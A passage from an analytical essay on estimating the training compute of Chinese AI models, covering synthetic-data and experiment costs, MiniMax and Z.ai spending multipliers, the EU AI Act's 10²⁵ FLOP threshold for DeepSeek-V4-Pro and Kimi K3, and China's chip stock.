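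Equal shares add up correctly, but each model's total then depends on how many others use the dataset. The first developer to use it would be assigned all 1.4 × 10²³ FLOP of generation, then only a hundredth of that once 99 others had used it, even though its model had not changed. Dividing the compute works better within one company. Alibaba trained all eight Qwen3 models on the same data, so it could divide the generation compute among them in proportion to their pre-training compute. For 1 trillion tokens generated by the 72-billion-parameter model, this would add about 0.8% to each model's compute. Assigning the full amount to every model would more than double the total for the smallest, Qwen3-0.6B, whose own pre-training took only 1.3 × 10²³ FLOP.

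If the purpose is to describe what went into one model, it is reasonable to include all the compute used to generate its synthetic training data. Totals calculated this way can't be added together, because the compute for data shared between models would be counted more than once, just as adding K2's compute to K2.5's counts K2 twice.

Casper and colleagues would exempt public datasets, partly because records of their origins are often poor and anyone can use them for free. The European Commission (2025) also exempts public synthetic data. For the hundred students together, the exemption leaves out only 0.04% of the computation. But two identical models would get different totals if one developer generated the text privately and the other downloaded it. A company could also publish its own dataset shortly before training to avoid counting the computation used to generate it, so Casper and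 colleagues suggest that regulators might still count resources a developer had released within about the previous six months.

Comparisons of individual models are most useful when they give the 6ND estimate and the generation compute as separate figures and name the teacher. Readers can then include the generation compute or leave it out, depending on their question. Neither figure should include the compute used to train the teacher, unless the developer trained the teacher for that student.

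No rule works well for AI-written text that developers collect from the web without knowing its origin. Denain and Wu mention Andon Labs' finding that Z.ai's GLM-5 often identifies itself as Claude. Z.ai could have deliberately trained it on Claude's answers, but the model could also have picked this up from answers that other people had posted online.

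## Ablations, failed runs and unreleased models

Before a final training run, a developer trains many other models to work out how to do it, and it releases few of them.

The experiments that use the least compute are ablations on small models. In an ablation, the developer trains two models that differ in one element, such as the attention design or the share of code in the data, and compares their errors or test scores. A change that helps a small model may not help a large one, so the developer repeats promising tests at larger sizes.

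A scaling-law sweep is a series of training runs with different model sizes and amounts of data. The developer fits a curve to the results and uses it to predict how a much larger run will perform. Google DeepMind trained more than 400 models for the Chinchilla paper, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters. The largest runs usually account for most of a sweep's compute. If a developer trains ten models at each of four compute budgets, 10²⁰, 10²¹, 10²² and 10²³ FLOP, the ten runs at the largest budget use 90% of the sweep's compute. The whole sweep takes 1.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about a third of the compute used to pre-train DeepSeek-V3.

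Other runs train models intended to become products. A developer may abandon such a run because the model stops improving, or finish it and withhold the model because a competitor has released a better one.

### The experiments in the V3 report

The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* excludes "prior research and ablation experiments on architectures, algorithms, or data" from its $5.576 million figure, but describes some of those experiments in enough detail to estimate their compute.

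DeepSeek tested its main design choices at two model sizes. The small model had 15.7 billion total parameters and 2.4 billion active ones, and the large model had 228.7 billion and 20.9 billion. Most tests compared a run that used the design choice with one that didn't.

| What DeepSeek tested | Small models | Large models | 6ND estimate (10²³ FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-token prediction | 2 runs, 1.33 trillion tokens each | 2 runs, 540 billion tokens each | 1.74 |
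| A new way to balance the load between experts | 2 runs, 1.33 trillion tokens each | 2 runs, 578 billion tokens each | 1.83 |
| FP8 instead of BF16 | 2 runs, 1.33 trillion tokens each | 2 runs, about 900 billion tokens each | 2.64 |
| A coarser way of rounding numbers to FP8 | 1 run, about 300 billion tokens | None | 0.04 |
| Total | | | 6.25 |

The first two rows add up to 3.6 × 10²³ FLOP, or 11% of V3's pre-training compute. The other two rows are less certain because DeepSeek gives only rounded total sizes for those runs, 16 billion and 230 billion parameters, so the estimate assumes the same active parameter counts as before. All the runs together come to 19% of V3's pre-training compute. At the speed of V3's own run, they would have taken about 500,000 GPU-hours and cost $1 million at DeepSeek's assumed rental price.

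This sum is a lower bound. DeepSeek also compared load-balancing methods on models with 1 billion and 3 billion parameters, but it doesn't report how many tokens it trained them on. The sum also excludes any searches for the best data mixture or learning rate. V3 took its attention and expert designs from DeepSeek-V2, so the tests of those designs took place during V2's development.

Developers also have little reason to publish ideas that didn't work. The run in the last row is an exception. The model's error began to grow instead of falling, and DeepSeek used the result to explain why it had chosen a finer method. Most of the tests DeepSeek describes support a feature of the finished model, and we can't tell from them how many other features it tried and dropped.

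### What MiniMax and Z.ai spent

Company accounts can include spending on unpublished experiments. MiniMax and Z.ai listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026, and their filings included their spending on research and development compute. In March, Denain and Wu compared this spending with the estimated cost of the final training runs for the companies' released models.

They took most of the FLOP estimates from Epoch AI's database and converted them to GPU-hours and then to dollars. They used the H800's BF16 peak speed, except for one model that MiniMax trained in FP8. They assumed an MFU of 15% to 35% for pre-training and supervised fine-tuning, a lower range for reinforcement learning, and a price of $1.50 to $3.00 per GPU-hour. Where a company had released both a base model and a fine-tuned version, they counted the base model's training once.

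To see how much these assumptions mattered, Denain and Wu ran a simulation with 50,000 draws. Each draw picked a random MFU and price, mostly from within the assumed ranges, varied the compute of models for which it was poorly known, and recalculated the cost of the final runs. Every model in a draw got the same price and the same MFU for a given type of training, because Denain and Wu thought these depended mainly on the market and the period. An MFU that is too high for one model is then too high for all, so the errors don't cancel and the final ranges are wider.

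The next table gives their central results and their earlier estimate for OpenAI. The multiplier is total R&D compute spending divided by spending on final runs.

| Company | Spending period | R&D compute | Share for final runs | Multiplier | Everything else |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | 4.4 | $109 million |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | 8.1 | $189 million |
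| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% | 10.4 | $4.5 billion |

The multipliers are therefore about 4, 8 and 10. "Everything else" includes synthetic data generation as well as experiments, so adding the compute used to generate training data to a multiplied total would count it twice. Denain and Wu also count post-training as part of the final run, so multiplying a 6ND estimate, which covers only pre-training, would give too low a total.

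The OpenAI figure is the least reliable of the three because it doesn't come from published accounts. Epoch AI started from press reports of $3 billion for training compute and $1 billion for research compute. The $1 billion was one year's share of a cost spread over "multiple years". Epoch AI assumed two years, which makes $2 billion for research and $5 billion in total. With three years, the total would be $6 billion and the final runs' share would be 8%. GPT-4.5 accounts for about $390 million of the roughly $480 million estimated for OpenAI's final runs. That estimate for GPT-4.5 uses the middle of Epoch AI's assumed ranges, which were 40,000 to 100,000 H100s running for 90 to 165 days.

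### Problems with the spending figures

The totals for the Chinese companies fit poorly with other figures from the same institute. Epoch AI's separate breakdown of company spending puts MiniMax's R&D compute at $142 million for the first three quarters of 2025. Denain and Wu have $141 million for those three quarters plus the one before. Both can be right only if they use different definitions of R&D compute. If MiniMax spent at a steady rate, four quarters would come to $189 million, and its multiplier would rise from 4.4 to 5.9.

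The same breakdown gives $183 million for Z.ai in the first half of 2025. That leaves only $33 million of Denain and Wu's $216 million for the second half of 2024, which looks too low. CnTechPost's *Chinese AI star Zhipu sees wider loss on R&D spending* (2026), which uses Z.ai's older name, reports R&D expenses of 3.18 billion yuan in 2025, 44.9% more than in 2024. The 2024 figure must therefore have been about 2.2 billion yuan, or $305 million. If Z.ai spent half of that in the second half of the year, and compute took the same share of R&D as in the first half of 2025, its compute spending in the second half of 2024 was around $126 million. The total for the two half-years would then be about $309 million, and the multiplier nearly 12.

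Z.ai's spending was probably higher still, because its figure covers only fees to outside computing services, and Z.ai also owns and leases some equipment. MiniMax's accounts don't have this gap because it rents all its R&D compute.

### One video model and several assumptions

MiniMax's share for final runs depends heavily on Hailuo 02, a video model whose training compute it hasn't disclosed. Denain and Wu estimate that the model cost $5 million to $51 million to train, with a median of $18 million. They say this is about 40% of MiniMax's final-run spending, although $18 million is more than half of the $32 million implied by a 22.6% share. Without the Hailuo family, the share falls to 12.2%, with a 90% range of 6.4% to 23.5%, and the multiplier rises to about 8. That calculation removes Hailuo's final runs but keeps the experiments behind them in the total, so it overstates the multiplier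 for MiniMax's other models.

Denain and Wu defend the estimate by noting that Hailuo brought in 32.7% of MiniMax's 2025 revenue and that companies tend to spend more on training their important products. MiniMax's chief executive, Yan Junjie, later reportedly said that text models get about four times the training resources of video models, which suggests a lower share for Hailuo (Liu 2026, *上半年收入超去年全年，MiniMax创始人：下一阶段拼速度和决策*). If that ratio had applied to final runs in 2025, Hailuo would have cost about $4 million and MiniMax's multiplier would be between 6 and 7. But Yan was describing August 2026. By then most of MiniMax's revenue came from businesses and developers, so the company may have moved resources from video to text.

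DeepSeek disclosed the GPU-hours used for V3, which makes it possible to check the conversion to dollars. Using the middle of Denain and Wu's ranges, an MFU of about 23% and a price of about $2.10 per GPU-hour, V3's pre-training would cost $8.5 million. DeepSeek's own figure was $5.3 million, mainly because its MFU was 35% by the same measure. If MiniMax and Z.ai were as efficient as DeepSeek, their final runs cost less than Denain and Wu estimated and their multipliers are higher.

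For reinforcement learning, the study assumes an MFU of 5% to 20% in the main text but 1% to 10% in the appendix. The geometric midpoints of these ranges are about 10% and 3%, so the choice changes the cost of reinforcement learning by a factor of three. If this stage took a tenth of a final run's FLOP, using the lower range would raise the cost of the whole run by more than 40%. DeepSeek's figures for R1-Zero imply an MFU of roughly 4% to 6%, which is closer to the midpoint of the appendix's range.

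Timing also affects the share of spending attributed to final runs. Denain and Wu matched each year of spending with the models released in a year that began and ended one quarter later. A company that is growing quickly spends part of its budget on experiments for larger models that will be released after that period, so its final runs look like a smaller share than they would if one followed a single model from its first experiment to its release. MiniMax's R&D expenses, for example, rose 138.8% from a year earlier to $297 million in the first half of 2026, according to Bu (2026), in *MiniMax上半年收入同比暴增283%，开放平台成第一大收入来源，经调整净亏损扩大111.2%*.

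Z.ai's newer accounts show how hard it has become to separate final runs from other spending. In its *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* (2026), the company reports R&D expenses of about $317 million, including salaries. In August it released GLM-5.3-Flash, a new design with 18 billion active parameters, pre-trained on a dataset of about 30 trillion tokens. One pass over that dataset takes 3.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Under Denain and Wu's assumptions, this would cost $4 million to $18 million, or 1% to 6% of the six months' R&D expenses.

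Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in the same month, with the same architecture and parameter counts as GLM-5.2, and says the only difference is a month spent scaling up post-training. That month's compute counts toward GLM-5.3's final run, but Z.ai doesn't disclose how much compute it used. Z.ai also calls the month close to "a controlled experiment" on whether more post-training helps, so the same compute could also count as research. It would therefore be wrong to conclude that Z.ai's multiplier is now 17 or more.

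### From dollars to operations

The multipliers describe spending. The multiplier for FLOP is lower because experiments use chips less efficiently than final runs do. The next table gives the FLOP multiplier for each company, assuming that everything outside the final runs had half their MFU.

| Company | Multiplier in dollars | Multiplier in FLOP at half the MFU |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax | 4.4 | 2.7 |
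| Z.ai | 8.1 | 4.6 |
| OpenAI | 10.4 | 5.7 |

Nobody has published the MFU of a company's experiments, so the figure of one half is a guess. Using the higher spending totals for MiniMax and Z.ai would raise their FLOP multipliers to about 3.5 and 6.3.

None of these corrections changes the main result. Final runs made up 22.6% of MiniMax's spending according to the published figure, so more than three-quarters went to other things, and most of the corrections lower the final-run share. Cunningham likewise writes that the final run may take a fifth or less of a development programme's compute, but doesn't show a calculation. It is much less certain how far the dollar multiplier exceeds 4, and three companies are too few to establish a normal value.

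### Whether followers need fewer experiments

There is a good argument that the multiplier should be lower for companies behind the frontier. A leading developer has many plausible directions to explore and spends compute on the ones that fail. A follower can read the leader's papers, hire its staff, study how its models behave or train on their outputs. Even knowing that something is possible helps it choose what to try. It should therefore be able to skip many experiments and use a larger share of its compute for final runs.

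MiniMax's 22.6% fits this prediction, but Z.ai's 12.3% doesn't clearly fit it because it is close to OpenAI's 9.6%. Without Hailuo, all three companies' figures are between 9% and 13%. Denain and Wu conclude that the evidence is too weak to decide.

Developers have sometimes copied new AI systems quickly and with few resources. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) describes a small academic team that came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release. After OpenAI released o1, the first reasoning model, several other developers followed within months, some with several times less training compute.

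The same essay gives reasons to doubt that copying helps followers much. MiniMax and Z.ai still spend far more on experiments than on final runs. A follower needs time to work out which of the leader's methods matter and train a new model, while the leader moves on. The leader can also copy the follower, especially if the follower publishes its weights and methods. But the last two points concern whether a company with a tenth of the compute can catch up, and a follower could stay behind even if copying saved it most of the cost of experiments.

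In absolute terms, OpenAI spent about 41 times as much as MiniMax outside final runs, but only about 15 times as much on final runs. Both companies released models that were competitive for their time, which suggests that MiniMax did avoid many experiments. The comparison is imperfect because OpenAI had more products and was trying to build stronger models. A company with little money may also skip experiments that would have helped it.

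### Applying the multipliers to DeepSeek and Moonshot

Neither DeepSeek nor Moonshot has published accounts like those of MiniMax and Z.ai. If the FLOP multipliers of 2.7 to 5.7 applied to them, DeepSeek would have used 0.9 × 10²⁵ to 1.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP to develop V3. Moonshot would have used 6 × 10²⁵ to 13 × 10²⁵ FLOP to develop Kimi K3, whose pre-training took an estimated 2.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Post-training would raise both ranges.

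One reason for caution is that companies pay for computing in different ways. A company that rents chips by the hour saves money by cancelling an experiment, while one that owns its chips pays little more than the electricity for each extra experiment and may therefore run more of them. *What we learned from 1,604 Chinese AI job postings* (Wu, Denain and Ho, 2026) found postings for data centre work at DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. Moonshot's describe a mixture of rented and self-built capacity. MiniMax's old multiplier may therefore not apply even to its own next models.

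DeepSeek and Moonshot concentrate on language models, while MiniMax also makes video models, which need their own experiments. DeepSeek's changes to attention and number formats suggest that it does a lot of research for each model it releases, which points to a higher multiplier.

In January 2025, SemiAnalysis estimated that DeepSeek had access to around 50,000 Nvidia Hopper chips, a generation that includes the H800, and that its servers had cost about $1.6 billion. Many commentators compared this with the $5.576 million for V3. The ratio is almost 300, but it isn't a development multiplier, because the servers would last for years and DeepSeek also used them to answer customers' questions and shared them with High-Flyer, the hedge fund behind it. Some of the chips were also H20s, which are much slower than H800s at training.

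In one year, 50,000 chips provide 438 million chip-hours, about 157 times V3's total. That is the most DeepSeek could have used for research on that hardware, and the published ablations give the minimum. If the SemiAnalysis estimate was right, DeepSeek's development compute for V3 was between 1.2 and roughly 150 times that of the final run. The multipliers from MiniMax, Z.ai and OpenAI fall well inside this range and are the best available guide to the true value.

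A multiplier should also apply only once to all the models a company developed together. DeepSeek trained V4-Flash and V4-Pro from the same research programme, so an estimate should add up their final runs before multiplying. A separate estimate for V4-Flash would include experiments that DeepSeek would have needed for V4-Pro anyway. Experiments also don't have to grow in proportion to the final run. V4-Pro's pre-training took three times as much compute as V3's, so if DeepSeek's research budget less than tripled, its multiplier fell.

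### DeepSeek's reported failure on Huawei chips

DeepSeek has never described the best-known failed run at a Chinese developer. In August 2025 the Financial Times reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that DeepSeek had tried to train R1's successor on Huawei's Ascend chips after encouragement from the authorities. It ran into persistent technical problems and couldn't complete a successful training run, even though Huawei sent engineers to help. According to the newspaper, DeepSeek went back to Nvidia chips for training, kept Ascend chips for running the finished model, and had to delay the release.

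The newspaper's account isn't detailed enough to calculate the lost compute, which would require the number of chips and how long they ran. For scale, suppose DeepSeek used 10,000 Ascend chips for 30 days at 6 × 10¹³ FLOP/s each, about the speed that LongCat-2.0's training implies. That would be 1.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, nearly half of V3's pre-training compute. Chips that keep crashing do far fewer operations, so the attempt could have taken a lot of chip and staff time while adding little to the FLOP total.

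Later evidence is consistent with a continued preference for Nvidia chips in the largest training runs. According to Cunningham, Reuters reported that DeepSeek used Ascend chips for some of V4's training, but nothing shows that this included pre-training. DeepSeek could have used them only for fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or data generation. Wu and colleagues think that Chinese companies often use domestic chips to run models but rarely to pre-train large ones. Meituan's LongCat-2.0 is the main exception.

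Companies can still use domestic chips for much of the work before a final run. Cunningham points out that a company can run experiments and evaluations on a mixture of chips and reserve its large, uniform clusters for the main run. DeepSeek similarly used older A100s for the experiments that preceded R1. The chips named in a technical report may therefore differ from those used for most of the development work, and an estimate based only on a company's H800s and the length of the final run would miss these experiments.

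### Runs without rollbacks

Some developers report that their final runs went smoothly. A common problem in large runs is a loss spike, in which the model's error suddenly jumps. If the error doesn't come back down, the developer has to roll back, resuming training from an earlier copy of the weights. DeepSeek reports no rollbacks or irrecoverable spikes for V3, and Meituan reports the same for LongCat-2.0. Moonshot reports no spikes for Kimi K2.

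Rollbacks make the 6ND estimate too low. Suppose a developer trains on 10 trillion tokens, finds that the model has gone wrong, returns to the copy saved at 9 trillion and continues to 15 trillion. The chips have processed 16 trillion tokens, but the developer will probably report 15 trillion, so the estimate misses about 6% of the operations. If V3, K2 and LongCat-2.0 were trained without rollbacks, as claimed, their estimates don't have this error.

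Outsiders can't verify such claims from the weights. Meituan supports its account by describing safeguards, including software that makes repeated calculations give identical results and systems that detect random memory errors. But it doesn't disclose how often its chips failed or how much time it lost to saving copies of the model and restarting, and a run with no rollbacks can still lose many chip-hours to crashes.

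The claims also cover only the run that succeeded. A developer could abandon two training runs, start again with different settings, and truthfully report that the third run had no rollbacks.

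## What an estimate can show about legal thresholds, chip stocks and the gap with US developers

Lawyers use training compute to determine which rules apply to a model. Officials use it to judge how many advanced chips China has, and analysts use it to measure how far Chinese developers are behind American ones. All of these conclusions need premises that the estimate doesn't supply. They also need different levels of accuracy. A 5% error can change which rules apply, but even a factor of 2 barely matters when judging a country's chip stock.

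### The EU's threshold and the American ones

Under the EU's AI Act, a model usually counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ FLOP and it can generate language, or images or video from text. Even Alibaba's smallest Qwen3 model, with 0.6 billion parameters, exceeds that compute threshold.

The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses "systemic risk", meaning a risk of harm on the scale of society or the whole EU market. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model crossing this threshold, or of learning that it will. The developer must also assess and reduce the risks, protect the model against theft and report serious incidents. The threshold matters especially for Chinese developers because open-source models lose their exemption from some documentation duties if they pose systemic risk, as Mayer Brown's *EU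 AI Act News* (2026) notes. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine developers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act set a threshold ten times higher, at 10²⁶ operations. California also counts the operations used for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning after the original training run.

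To place a model above or below one of these legal thresholds, an analyst has to assume that the developer's figures are right, that the operations 6ND leaves out are too few to matter, and that the estimate covers the same computation as the legal definition.

### Which compute the Commission counts

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) tell developers to count all compute that contributed to the model's capabilities, but several exceptions narrow this rule considerably.

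| Work | Counts towards 10²⁵ FLOP |
|---|---|
| Pre-training and fine-tuning | Yes |
| Generating private synthetic data, including text the developer discards | Yes |
| Training earlier weights that the model builds on | Yes |
| Generating synthetic data that is publicly available | No |
| Training a teacher model for distillation | No |
| Training reward models and value models | No |
| Exploratory research and failed experiments with synthetic data | No |
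| Evaluations and safety tests | No |
| Recomputing activations to save memory | No |

Reinforcement learning falls under the general rule because it updates the model's parameters. The legal total is therefore close to the final training run's compute and excludes most of what the development multipliers measure.

The Commission also treats everything a developer does to a model after its large pre-training run as part of the same model. Kimi K2.5's total therefore includes K2's pre-training, and any further training Moonshot does on K2.5 would add to that total.

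Developers can use any method they believe is accurate to within 30%. The European Commission describes two, one based on chip time and the other on the model's architecture. Every operation counts equally, whatever its number format.

The guidelines give the 6ND formula only for "some dense large language models" and define N as the total number of parameters. For DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a mixture-of-experts model with 1.6 trillion parameters, the formula would give 3.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, above even the American thresholds. Its developer has to count the operations used for each token instead.

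The Commission's footnote on attention contains a mistake. Kaplan and colleagues found that attention between tokens takes little compute if the model's width is much larger than a twelfth of the context length, but the footnote compares the context length with the number of parameters instead. By that test, an estimate for a model with 1 billion parameters could leave out attention even for sequences of a million tokens, where attention would usually take most of the compute.

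### DeepSeek-V4-Pro, 3% below the line

With 49 billion active parameters and 33 trillion tokens, the 6ND rule gives 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP for V4-Pro, 3% below the EU threshold. Slightly more than a trillion extra tokens would raise the estimate to the threshold. Even if the two inputs had been rounded down from 49.5 billion parameters and 33.5 trillion tokens, the estimate would be only 9.95 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

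Attention probably does close it. *DeepSeek-V4* gives the settings needed for a rough count. Each of V4-Pro's 61 layers has 128 query heads with a head dimension of 512. About half the layers merge every four tokens into one entry, and the others merge every 128. Every layer also attends to the 128 most recent tokens individually.

DeepSeek began training with sequences of about 4,000 tokens. In a full sequence of that length, an average token attends to roughly 640 entries in a lightly compressed layer and 144 in a heavily compressed one. Each entry takes 12 × 512 FLOP per head, so attention takes about 19 billion FLOP per token, compared with 294 billion for the parameters. Including attention raises the total by 6%, to 1.03 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

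Attention may add less than this, because DeepSeek packed several documents into each sequence and blocked attention between them. If every document were about 1,100 tokens long, attention would add the missing 3%. Later stages used sequences of 16,000, 64,000 and one million tokens, which increases the figure, but DeepSeek doesn't state how many tokens it trained on at each length.

V4-Pro's multi-token prediction module adds about 3.5% more compute. With attention at full sequence length, the total is then about 1.07 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

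DeepSeek's count of 49 billion parameters may include the input embedding, which has about 0.9 billion parameters and takes no arithmetic. If it does, the starting figure falls to 9.5 × 10²⁴ and the gap widens to 5%. Attention and the extra prediction together would probably still close the gap.

Post-training may not supply the missing 3%. Read literally, the guidelines exclude the compute used to train V4's specialist models, because those models are teachers for distillation. This exclusion is close to the loophole Casper and colleagues warned about. The final stage does count, but at 10N per token it would need about 0.6 trillion tokens to add 3%, around 14 times the middle estimate for R1-Zero.

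DeepSeek also reports going back to earlier copies of the weights when loss spikes disrupted V4's training. If V4-Pro repeated 1.1 trillion tokens' worth of training this way, that alone would bring the total the chips performed to just over 10²⁵ operations. The guidelines don't address whether to count updates that a developer later discards.

V4-Pro is therefore more likely to be above the threshold than below it, but nobody outside DeepSeek can establish this. The 30% tolerance also makes it harder to show that a developer broke the rules. If the true total is 1.07 × 10²⁵, a reported estimate of 9.7 × 10²⁴ is only 10% off. DeepSeek would have a weak excuse for leaving attention out of its estimate, though, since its engineers know the exact settings and have included attention in their own published counts. Any further training of V4-Pro would raise the total.

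### Kimi K3 and the other large models

Kimi K3's position is clearer, even though Moonshot hasn't disclosed its token count. With 104.2 billion active parameters, K3 reaches 10²⁵ FLOP after 16 trillion training tokens, which is close to the bottom of the range of token counts considered earlier.

| Model | 6ND estimate (FLOP) | Relative to 10²⁵ | Increase needed to reach 10²⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|
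| Kimi K2.5 | 6.0 × 10²⁴ | 40% below | 17-fold |
| GLM-5 | 6.8 × 10²⁴ | 32% below | 15-fold |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 9.7 × 10²⁴ | 3% below | 10-fold |
| LongCat-2.0 | 1.0 × 10²⁵ | 1% above | 10-fold |
| Kimi K3 with 15 trillion tokens | 9.4 × 10²⁴ | 6% below | 11-fold |
| Kimi K3 with 35 trillion tokens | 2.2 × 10²⁵ | 2.2 times the line | 4.6-fold |
| Kimi K3 with 50 trillion tokens | 3.1 × 10²⁵ | 3.1 times the line | 3.2-fold |

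K3 falls below the EU threshold only with the lowest count, which already looked implausible. Even then, including attention and a moderate amount of post-training would put it above the threshold. The estimate for LongCat-2.0 is just above the threshold, and the true figure should be higher because Meituan's token count is a lower bound and the estimate leaves out attention and post-training.

None of these models comes near the American threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP on pre-training alone. To reach it, K3 would have needed about 160 trillion tokens, or post-training that took several times as much compute as pre-training. Moonshot's development compute may have passed 10²⁶ FLOP if the multipliers from other companies apply, but California's definition covers the model's training and later modifications, not every experiment that preceded it.

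Crossing the EU threshold doesn't prove that a model is dangerous. A developer can argue that its model lacks the capabilities of the most advanced models, if it supplies the evidence, and the Commission can classify a model below the threshold as a systemic risk. Whether V4-Pro's total is 1.07 × 10²⁵ or 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP determines whether the developer or the Commission has to make the case, but it is almost no evidence of what the model can do.

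The EU may change its threshold. The Commission can do so without new legislation, and France and Germany have pushed for a higher one, according to *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025). The Commission's priorities for 2026 included a review of the threshold, according to *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (LexisNexis, 2026). But in April the Commission still hadn't committed to an update, and tens of models were likely to cross the threshold within months (Bertuzzi, 2026, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*). If the EU adopted the American figure, every model in the table would fall below it.

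### Converting a run into chips and days

A training estimate also fixes a quantity of chip time, given a type of chip and a utilisation. For K3, suppose Moonshot used H800s at 35% of their BF16 peak, as DeepSeek did for V3:

2.2 × 10²⁵ / (0.35 × 989 trillion) ≈ 6.4 × 10¹⁰ GPU-seconds ≈ 740,000 GPU-days

The estimate can't show how many chips Moonshot used or for how long. Moonshot could have used 24,500 chips for a month or a third as many for three months.

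| Length of run | Chips with 15 trillion tokens | Chips with 35 trillion tokens | Chips with 50 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 10,500 | 24,500 | 35,000 |
| 90 days | 3,500 | 8,200 | 11,600 |
| 180 days | 1,700 | 4,100 | 5,800 |

The number of chips in the table varies by a factor of 20, and the type of chip adds more uncertainty. A 90-day run with 35 trillion tokens would take about 14,000 H800s at 20% utilisation. The same run would take about 47,000 Chinese accelerators running at 6 × 10¹³ FLOP/s, the speed that LongCat-2.0's training suggests.

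Release dates can narrow the range if we guess when training began. Moonshot released K2.5 in January 2026 and K3 in mid-July. If K3's pre-training took place entirely between those releases and lasted at most 150 days, it needed at least 4,900 H800s at the assumed utilisation. But Moonshot could have started training K3 before it finished K2.5, in which case fewer chips would have been enough.

If the token count is about right, Moonshot has performed at least 2.2 × 10²⁵ operations in total. Any compute it used for post-training, experiments and serving customers would add to that figure.

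A developer's announcements can mention chips without showing which ones it used for training. Kimi reports testing how well K3 could optimise software on Nvidia H200s and on chips from another vendor. Moonshot therefore had access to some H200s, but this isn't evidence that it trained K3 on them. Training on H200s wouldn't change the calculation above, because the H200 and H800 have the same peak BF16 throughput.

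### K3 and the size of China's chip stock

ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates that Chinese companies have access to chips equivalent to about 2.8 million H100s, with a 90% range of 1.8 million to 4.8 million. The total includes about 460,000 H100-equivalents of legally imported chips, 452,000 of smuggled chips and 904,000 of domestic ones. The remaining million or so are in data centres abroad, which Chinese companies use remotely.

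If the whole stock could train K3 at 35% utilisation, it would finish pre-training in about six hours. The 8,200 chips in the 90-day case are 0.3% of the total. Even the lowest stock in ChinaTalk's range would have been enough to train K3, so K3's training compute can't help to show where in that range the stock was.

Adding more models doesn't help much, because ten developers each doing a run like K3's over the same 90 days would use about 3% of the stock. A companion article in ChinaTalk also arrived at about 2.8 million, based on what companies need to train and serve their models. Because training runs use so little of the total, that method has to depend mainly on assumptions about experiments and customer use.

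K3's compute doesn't show that Moonshot must have used smuggled chips, although some people infer smuggling from the strength of a Chinese model. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese customers legally bought about 116,000 H800s before the US banned their sale in October 2023, and 8,200 H800s would be 7% of that number. K3's compute doesn't rule out smuggling either, since smuggled chips could have done the same operations. Purchase records or cloud contracts would be much better evidence.

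Remote access also means that a Chinese model may not have been trained on chips in China. A company in Beijing can train a model in Malaysia without importing any chips. The chips in a cluster need fast connections to each other, but the engineers can be thousands of kilometres away. For this reason, a ChinaTalk article's argument that communication delays probably prevent Chinese companies from using overseas chips for large training runs is weak. Restrictions on sending data abroad, which a reader raised in response to the article, seem a more serious obstacle.

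### How fast Chinese training compute has grown

The most careful comparison of training compute in China and elsewhere is now nearly two years old. Using a 7 January 2025 snapshot of its database, Epoch AI examined language and multimodal models that were among the ten largest in their group when released. It found that training compute had grown 2.9-fold a year in China since late 2021 and 4.8-fold a year elsewhere.

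The sample had 49 Chinese models and 60 from all other countries, not just the US, though American developers train most of the largest models. Epoch AI made a special effort to find Chinese models but warned that its coverage of them could still be worse. It inferred compute from benchmark scores for 11 important models that had no compute estimate, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It reports that leaving these estimates out would not have noticeably changed the result.

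The growth rates depend on the method used to fit the trend. A different statistical criterion gives growth of 3.5-fold a year for China and 4.3-fold elsewhere. At those rates, the gap between the two groups takes more than three years to double, compared with 17 months under the main figures.

Newer models don't settle the question. From DeepSeek-V3 in December 2024 to Kimi K3 in July 2026, compute grew about 3.4-fold a year, slightly faster than the old trend. But K3's token count is unknown, so the rate could be anywhere from 2.0-fold to 4.3-fold. It falls to 1.8-fold if the starting point is instead Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B from September 2024, which took about 7.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. A two-model comparison is too sensitive to the choice of models to replace a trend through dozens of them.

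In April 2026, Epoch AI revisited the gap in training compute and concluded that it had grown, "though not dramatically so". It called the picture confusing, partly because the best models aren't always the ones with the most training compute. It added that overall compute budgets would be a better measure of a company's position, but there is too little data on them. Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.ai combined.

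### Missing American figures

Comparisons of individual Chinese and US models are lopsided because outsiders know much more about the Chinese ones. An Epoch AI dataset that runs to December 2025 has compute estimates for DeepSeek-R1, Qwen3-235B-A22B and Kimi K2 Thinking, all rated "Likely" or "Confident", but none for Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro or GPT-5.1.

The available estimates for American models are mostly less certain and vary widely. The dataset gives 6.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP for OpenAI's GPT-5 and 5.0 × 10²⁶ for xAI's Grok 4, both rated "Speculative". Kimi K3, at 2.2 × 10²⁵, is behind them by factors of 3 and 23, respectively. Both American models came out about a year before K3, so neither ratio describes the gap when K3 was released.

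Errors are also less likely to cancel in this ratio than in a comparison of two DeepSeek models, because GPT-5's estimate comes from different evidence and may not have errors similar to K3's. Better token counts from Chinese developers would reduce the uncertainty in K3's estimate but not in GPT-5's.

### Equal compute and unequal models

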